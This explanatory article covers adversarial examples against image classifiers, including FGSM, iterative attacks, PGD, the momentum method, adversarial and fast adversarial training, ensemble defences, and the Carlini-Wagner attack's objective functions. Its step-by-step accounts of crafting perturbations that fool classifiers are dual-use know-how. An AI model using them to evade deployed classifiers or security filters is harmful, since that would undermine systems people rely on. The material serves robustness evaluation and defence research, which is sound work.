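# The Carlini-Wagner Attack and Other Iterative Attacks as Tests of Ensemble Defences

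## Adversarial examples, ensembles and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most of the research concerns pictures. A person sees no difference between the original photograph and the altered one, but the network labels them differently. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This kind of attack, on a classifier that has already been trained, is called an evasion attack. Tampering with the training data is a separate subject.

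An ensemble defence combines several classifiers or detectors in the hope that no small change to an input can fool them all. Researchers test such a defence by attacking it, and the strength of the attack limits what they can conclude.

### Classifiers and their scores

To a computer, a grey-scale picture is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. A neural network used as a classifier turns this list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

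$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted class has both the largest logit and the largest probability.

Two quantities describe how well the classifier does on an input whose correct label y is known. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which is about 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and grows without limit as the probability of the correct class falls towards zero. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, which is 1.0 in the example. A negative margin means an error. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, because probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give the same loss for the first class as 0.4, 0.6 and 0, even though the classifier is right in one case and wrong in the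 other. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that cross-entropy is nonetheless the usual starting point for an attack.

Most attacks rely on the gradient of such a quantity with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead, adjusting them to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker changes the picture to raise the loss and leaves the weights as they are.

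### How large a change counts as small

Take an input x with correct label y, which the classifier C labels correctly, and a perturbation δ. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example within the budget ε if

$$C(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and needs C(x + δ) = t. Tramèr and colleagues point out that papers proposing attacks tend to use targeted ones, while papers proposing defences tend to test against untargeted ones. Each is the harder test of the paper's own claim, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

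The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size. For p of 1 or more the general formula is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and the research uses four cases. The table works them out for a picture of three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and two ways of changing it.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4) | δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
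| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second perturbation is smaller in three of the norms but larger in L0. An attack can make faint changes everywhere under an L∞ budget, or drastic changes in a few places under an L0 budget.

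Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) list the customary budgets in *Adversarial Frontiers*. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, they are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. A perturbation can be within the budget for one norm and exceed the budget for another. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A model can therefore pass a test in one norm and fail in another.

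None of these norms captures exactly what a person would notice, and real attackers need not keep to them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the setting highly limited but defends it as a minimum test, because a model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### What the attacker knows

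A claim of robustness also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The standard assumption about knowledge is white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence. A black-box attacker has less, perhaps only the labels the model returns. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only a small, replaceable secret stays hidden. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input would qualify as such a secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, but not the reverse.

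How the attacker uses that knowledge matters as much. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static attacker, who is unaware of any defence and runs existing methods unchanged, from an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack for the defence in place. A good defence must survive static attacks, but surviving them proves very little. Adaptive attacks can also be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen recent defences they examined. The inventors of most of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but weaker ones than the defence required.

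An attacker can sometimes fool a model without any access to it, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Transfer has been known since adversarial examples were first studied in deep networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of data. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes transfer between different techniques, such as from a neural network to a support vector machine, and between models built for different tasks.

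Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, investigated why adversarial examples transfer between models. They found that the adversarial perturbations of an input form a continuous region with about 25 independent directions, by their estimate, and that the regions of two models overlap significantly. They also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted class changes) and found them close together in every kind of direction they tried. But they also constructed cases in which transfer fails, and concluded that a defence might stop transferred examples even where a direct attack on the same model succeeds.

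### Two questions and a one-sided answer

An attacker can fix a budget and look for any error inside it, or can look for the smallest change that causes an error. In symbols, with L for the loss, the two problems are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \ \text{ such that } \ C(x+\delta) \neq y .$$

Attacks of the first type are called fixed-budget attacks, and the best known is projected gradient descent (PGD). Attacks of the second type, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, are called minimum-norm attacks. An exact solution to the second problem would answer the yes-or-no question for every budget. For example, if the smallest error-causing change to a picture has size 0.3, the picture is vulnerable at a budget of 0.5 and safe at 0.2. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute for deep networks, so attacks only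 approximate them.

The usual summary of a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Writing δ*(x) for the smallest error-causing perturbation of x, and counting it as zero where the model is wrong from the start, the true robust accuracy on N inputs is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \|\delta^*(x)\|_p > \varepsilon \,\big],$$

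where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. Plotted against ε this gives a falling curve, and a single published figure is one point on it. The choice of point can change the verdict. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget for their CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 55%. Anyone can confirm the 40 failures by running the model on the altered pictures. The other 55 pictures may have no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one, so 55% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Similarly, the distance a minimum-norm attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner gave an early demonstration that attacks can miss adversarial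 examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on every image.

Random testing can easily miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack searches for the fault deliberately, so a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness, though how much stronger depends on how well it searches. Errors in the search all make the model look more robust than it is, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, gives this overestimation as a main reason for standardising the tests.

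A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's answer on a particular input, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the model labels 30 of the 100 pictures correctly and each of those 30 has a certificate, the true robust accuracy is at least 30%. Combined with the attack result, this puts it between 30% and 55%. Carlini and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the specific inputs examined and gives no guarantee for the next one.

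### Ensembles and their aggregation rules

The models inside an ensemble are its members, and the aggregation rule turns their outputs into one answer. Three rules are common. Hard voting, or majority voting, counts the members' predicted labels. Soft voting averages their probabilities, and logit averaging averages the scores before softmax. For N members, with ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ the label predicted by member i, the ensemble's answer is the class k that maximises

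$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{(i)} = k\big], \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k^{(i)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_k^{(i)}$$

respectively. The choice has consequences even without an attacker. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, show that the three rules can give three different answers on the same logits, as they do with these invented numbers:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
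|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1, logits | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Member 2, logits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Member 3, logits | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Votes | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Average probability | 0.28 | **0.43** | 0.29 |
| Average logit | **2.33** | 2.00 | 1.73 |

Class C wins the vote because two members rank it first, each by a narrow margin. Class B wins when probabilities are averaged because member 3 gives it a probability close to one. Class A wins when logits are averaged, although no member ranks it first. The choice of rule also affects robustness. A member can contribute at most one vote or a probability of one, but its logits have no upper limit, so under logit averaging one badly fooled member can outweigh several that classify the input correctly.

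Many ensembles use less common rules to combine their members' outputs. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) tested using a randomly chosen member and taking a vote over each member's two most probable labels, as well as the usual votes and averages. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) picks a random subset of members for each prediction and adds up their probabilities. *CEAR* (2026) either uses the geometric median of the members' probabilities, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, or gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) takes a median of adjusted logits for each class. When the members are detectors of suspicious inputs, the system can reject an input if any one of them flags it. He and colleagues tested three detectors combined this way.

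The ensemble's decision rule determines how many members the attacker has to defeat. The attacker must defeat all of them at once under the any-detector rule, but under majority voting it is enough to push more than half to the same wrong label. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the corresponding guarantee as a theorem. If an ensemble has an odd number of members and a majority give the same verdict for every input within ε, the vote also gives that verdict. The theorem assumes members that are already robust, so it gives no guarantee for an ensemble of fragile ones.

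Adversarial training is one way to make an ensemble's members robust, and it is also the standard single-model defence that researchers compare ensembles with. At each training step, the trainer runs an attack on the current network to find perturbations δ that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. This amounts to solving min_θ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ).

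Ensemble defences are meant to combine members with different weaknesses, so that an attack that fools one member fails against others. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* states that the attacker must get past "multiple, independently trained decision boundaries", and Meng and colleagues found that an example which fooled one member often failed against another that had trained on differently transformed pictures. If an attack fooled each of three members 10% of the time and independently, it would fool a majority in only 2.8% of cases and all three in 0.1%. However, adversarial examples transfer between members, which therefore tend to fail together, and a white-box attacker can see every member and search for a single perturbation that works on them all. He and colleagues measured transfer between their three detectors, which were named after the researchers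 who had proposed them. Examples made to evade the Gong detector also evaded the Feinman detector 96% of the time and the Metzen detector 43% of the time, while examples made against Feinman evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Because failures overlap this much, and this unevenly, the ensemble's failure rate cannot be predicted by multiplying those of its members.

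## Single-step and iterative gradient attacks

A single-step attack computes the gradient once and makes one move. An iterative attack makes many small moves and recomputes the gradient after each. The extra gradients take more time to compute, but they let the attack follow the curvature of the loss, so a defence that withstands a single-step attack may still fail against an attack with ten steps.

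### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the best-known single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It rests on a linear approximation. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i, then for a small perturbation

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the attack:

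$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

A targeted version uses the loss for the target class t and subtracts the sign term, which makes t more likely.

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a CIFAR-10 picture that sum has 3,072 terms, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly, which lets small changes add up in this way. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples made with ε = 0.25.

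The FGSM calculation is exact only if the loss is linear across the whole perturbation budget. FGSM also finds the worst perturbation for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends on a single linear score. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it against a logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for deep networks. Many of these are linear only within separate regions of input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM example lie in different regions. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which counts against the linear explanation of adversarial examples, even though the attack it inspired works well.

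### Following a curved margin

An invented example with two input values shows how the approximation can fail. The attacker may change them by u and v, each between −1 and 1, so the L∞ budget is 1. After the change the margin is

$$m(u,v) = 0.5 - u - 0.2v + 1.5uv ,$$

and the attacker wants it below zero. Lowering the margin does the same job here as raising the loss. At the starting point (0, 0) the slopes are −1 in u and −0.2 in v, so increasing either value lowers the margin. FGSM therefore jumps to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a margin of −0.7 there, but the true margin is 0.8 and the attack fails. A shorter jump would fail too, because the margin never drops below 0.26 on the line between the two points.

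An iterative attack with sign steps of 0.25 starts in the same direction and then turns:

| Position | Margin | Slope in u | Slope in v | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.20 | raise u, raise v |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.29 | −0.63 | 0.18 | raise u, lower v |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | raise u, lower v |
| (0.75, −0.25) | −0.48 | | | the classifier is wrong |

The slope in v changes sign once u passes about 0.13. FGSM computes its only gradient before that point, while the iterative attack computes another one after it.

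### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into the basic iterative method by repeating it with a small step size α:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Clipping pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, they set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε. This gives 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16.

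They also introduced a targeted variant that aims for the class the model considers least likely. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two breeds of sled dog, whereas this variant can make it mistake a dog for an aeroplane. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy fell little further until ε exceeded 32, beyond which the attack increasingly destroyed the picture. The least-likely-class attack made the model misclassify most pictures even at fairly small budgets.

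Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, applies the same update from a random starting point:

$$x_0 = x + \text{random point with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, this is clipping. For the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten steps.

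The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times and reach different local maxima of the loss. To explore how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The maxima lay far apart, but their loss values were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. They tested only networks trained normally or against PGD, so their result is weak evidence about a network whose gradients mislead the attacker.

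### How much the extra steps gain

Carlini and Wagner compared the fast and iterative gradient sign attacks under the L∞ norm, using 1,000 images from each data set. For each attack, they searched for the smallest ε that worked, and they counted the attack as successful however large the perturbation was.

| Data set and goal | Fast gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 42% | 100% |
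| CIFAR-10, random target | 51% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet, random target | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet, least likely target | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 100% | 100% |

The fast attack moves in only one direction. Since the size of the change was not limited, each failure means that no step length tried in that direction produced the target class. The diagonal in the two-value example fails in the same way. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a straight line from a picture is unlikely to pass through the one the attacker wants.

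When any wrong label counted as success, the two attacks tied, each needing an average change of only 0.004 per pixel value. The search over ε helps FGSM here because it can find a short step that works. At a fixed budget, FGSM always moves the full distance and may overshoot. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured untargeted attacks on Inception v3 at a budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of pictures and the basic iterative method on all of them. A single-step test at a fixed budget can therefore overstate robustness even to untargeted attacks, which have the easier goal.

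### Training on single-step examples

Adversarial training is much cheaper with a single-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean pictures and the loss on FGSM examples, and cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, then trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with single-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They tested it with both kinds of attack, and at a budget of 16/255 its accuracy was as follows:

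| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single step to the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The training removed most of the damage from single-step attacks but gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Against the basic iterative method, the trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

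When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the model classified 87.0% of FGSM examples correctly at a budget of 16/255, but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so simple and predictable that the model can learn to infer the label from it. The effect vanished in their experiments when the attack was iterative or did not use the true label, and they advised evaluators to give FGSM the model's predicted label instead. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels and describes a different mechanism, in which a step along the gradient lowers the loss.

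Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training can end this way. A model can achieve a low loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does harm. It can also do so by bending its loss near the training pictures until a single gradient no longer points towards the harmful perturbations. In that case

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

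and the training loss is equally low in both cases. This is a form of gradient masking, a state in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports signs of gradient masking in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The trained model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's, so its loss had not simply become flat. Single-step examples made on the trained model itself gave it an error rate of 26.6%, while those made on an undefended Inception v4 gave it 36.3%. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, should do at least as well as an attacker without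 it, so this result shows that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that taking a small random step before computing the gradient avoids the problem with little extra computation. In the two-value example, after a random step to (0.25, −0.25), the slopes lead FGSM to raise u and lower v. Spending the remaining 0.75 of the budget in that direction leads to (1, −1), where the margin is −1.8. If the random step lowers u instead, FGSM still moves in the wrong direction, so the attack may need more than one try. On real models, this attack did significantly better than FGSM at the same budget, with or without adversarial training.

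Training on stronger attacks makes it harder for a model to lower its training loss without becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on iterative examples on ImageNet, and suspected that they needed much larger models. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with PGD on smaller images, reaching 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Both groups found that larger networks tended to be more robust. The drawback of iterative attacks is that they require many gradient computations per training step.

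### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD training takes a lot of computation, researchers returned to single-step training, now usually called fast adversarial training. It can produce robust models, but sometimes fails abruptly mid-run. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *SORA* (2026) groups the proposed remedies by method, including random starts and added noise, adjusted step sizes, and penalties on the loss.

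Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a CIFAR-10 network every few dozen training batches to track how its robustness collapsed. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, and the steepest part took only 75 batches. During the collapse, accuracy rose both on clean images and under PGD-3, a weaker attack with three steps of 2/255. Accuracy under PGD-3 reached 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the model. An iterative attack with too few steps can therefore be as misleading as FGSM.

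Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. Training methods of this kind often keep a running average of the weights, and in this experiment the average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Because the drift barely changes the training loss, training does not correct it. Pan therefore runs PGD-10 on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy drops too far. With a training method designed to keep the average robust, the resets prevented collapse in every run, whereas the same method without resets collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. Resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too.

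Other explanations focus on the examples or on what the network learns from them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, a few single-step examples begin to lower the loss instead of raising it, and that penalising these examples prevents the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsed network had almost completely forgotten the features that classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. These accounts may describe different stages of one failure. Pan observes that the collapse has reappeared in another form after each new fix, which is a reason to test every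 such model with a long iterative attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which trains one model while other models supply training examples. Despite its name, the method is not an ensemble defence, because the trained model alone classifies new inputs.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure with three helper models. To train a model F, the defender first trains F₁, F₂ and F₃ with different settings and then keeps them fixed. The defender uses FGSM to make adversarial examples on each of the three, then trains F on these and on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues also include examples made on F itself. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so many of those made on the helpers would also fool F. Because the helpers are fixed, F cannot lower its loss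 on their examples by distorting its own gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues designed this method to defend against black-box attackers, who must rely on transfer. Their best model won the first round of the defence competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where other entrants attacked it without having access to it. This result is not direct evidence of robustness to white-box attacks, and it does not show whether combining several models at test time would help.

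### Transfer and the momentum method

More steps usually make an attack stronger against the model that supplies the gradients, but early experiments suggested that the resulting examples transfer less well to other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made examples on one Inception v3 model and tested them on another that differed only in its random initial weights and the order of its training data. Of the examples that fooled the first model, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the details of one network.

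Part of the gap arises because these percentages exclude pictures that failed to fool the source model, and FGSM produces more of those. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every picture, the target's error rates were 52% for FGSM, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the least-likely-class attack. FGSM had a clearer lead, 28% to 17%, when they counted an error only if the true class was missing from the model's five best guesses.

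Dong and colleagues developed the momentum iterative method as a reply to this trade-off. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The sum g starts at zero, and the step size is ε divided by the number of steps. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every step a comparable influence. With μ = 0 the method reduces to the basic iterative method. The attacks transferred best with μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255, with ten steps for both iterative methods.

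| Examples made on | Tested on | FGSM | Basic iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 32.7% | 35.8% | 65.6% |
| three other models, logits averaged | Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |

The third row contains an exception to the rule that single-step examples transfer better than iterative ones. The rule fails in the fourth row, where the gradient comes from several models at once. A perturbation that must fool three networks can rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

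Dong and colleagues attribute the success of momentum to steadier directions, which carry the attack past local maxima specific to the source model. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a steady direction produces a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. FGSM has the same advantage because it changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. In an iterative attack with these small steps, a pixel value that changes direction ends up short of the budget.

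The momentum method also showed that ensemble adversarial training gives only limited protection. Dong and colleagues held out one model trained that way, made adversarial examples on six others and tested them on the held-out model. FGSM examples fooled it 15.0% of the time, basic iterative examples 18.7% and momentum examples 40.3%. The most resistant of the three models they tested this way still misclassified 23.3% of the momentum examples.

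The same distinction applies to tests of ensemble defences. An evaluator who makes examples on one member and then tests them on the whole ensemble is measuring transfer, and adding plain iterations can make the defence look stronger. If the gradients come from all the members, the extra iterations are much more likely to help the attack.

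## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works

Unlike PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, and its result for each picture is the distance between the original and the altered version. Carlini and Wagner designed versions of the attack for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. The L0 and L∞ versions build on the L2 version.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

For a target class t, the L2 attack tries to solve

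$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

Gradient descent cannot handle the first condition directly. The predicted class stays the same while the pixels change and then switches all at once, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier answers t. They then add f to the squared distance with a weight c:

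$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the picture towards the target class. The constant c sets how much the perturbation can grow in exchange for a given fall in f. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already used a penalty of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as f and the standard optimiser L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner's main contributions were their choice of f and the care they took in setting c.

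An invented linear classifier with two inputs shows what c does. Its margin is 5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, any wrong label counts as a success, and the example ignores the limits on pixel values. The attack minimises

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c\,\max(5 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2,\ 0).$$

While the margin is positive, the derivatives are zero where 2δ₁ + 3c = 0 and 2δ₂ + 4c = 0. The solution is therefore δ = (−1.5c, −2c), which has length 2.5c and leaves a margin of 5 − 12.5c.

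| c | Solution δ | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.15, −0.2) | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 1 |

At c = 0.2 the attack stops halfway to the boundary, because going further would increase the distance term by more than it reduces the penalty. At c = 0.4 it reaches the boundary, at a distance of 1. This is the minimum, since the distance from the origin to the line where the margin is zero is 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. A margin of zero is a tie, so a strict error needs a tiny extra push. Larger values of c give the same solution, because the penalty is zero at the boundary and going beyond it would only add distance.

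An exact solver could therefore use any c of 0.4 or more, but gradient descent has trouble with large values. With c = 40 and a step size of 0.01, the first step leads to (−1.2, −1.6), twice as far as necessary. The penalty is then zero, and the distance term shrinks the perturbation by 2% per step. After 34 such steps the distance is 1.006. The next step crosses back over the boundary, and the one after that increases the distance to almost 3.

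In the linear model, the attack still passes close to the best solution because every step follows the same line. In a real network, the first large step can land in a region where the gradients point elsewhere, and the search may end at a distant adversarial example without coming near the closest one. Carlini and Wagner call such steps overly greedy because they follow whatever direction lowers f fastest and ignore the distance. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but it found larger perturbations at those higher values.

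### Seven candidates for the objective

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions for f, using 1,000 instances and 20 rounds of search for c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. The functions ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner published the MNIST figures. The distances in the table are averages over successful attacks only.

| Objective | Random target: distance | Success | Hardest target: distance | Success |
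|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f₂: highest other probability minus the target's, floored at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f₄: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f₅: logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
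| f₆: highest other logit minus the target's, floored at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

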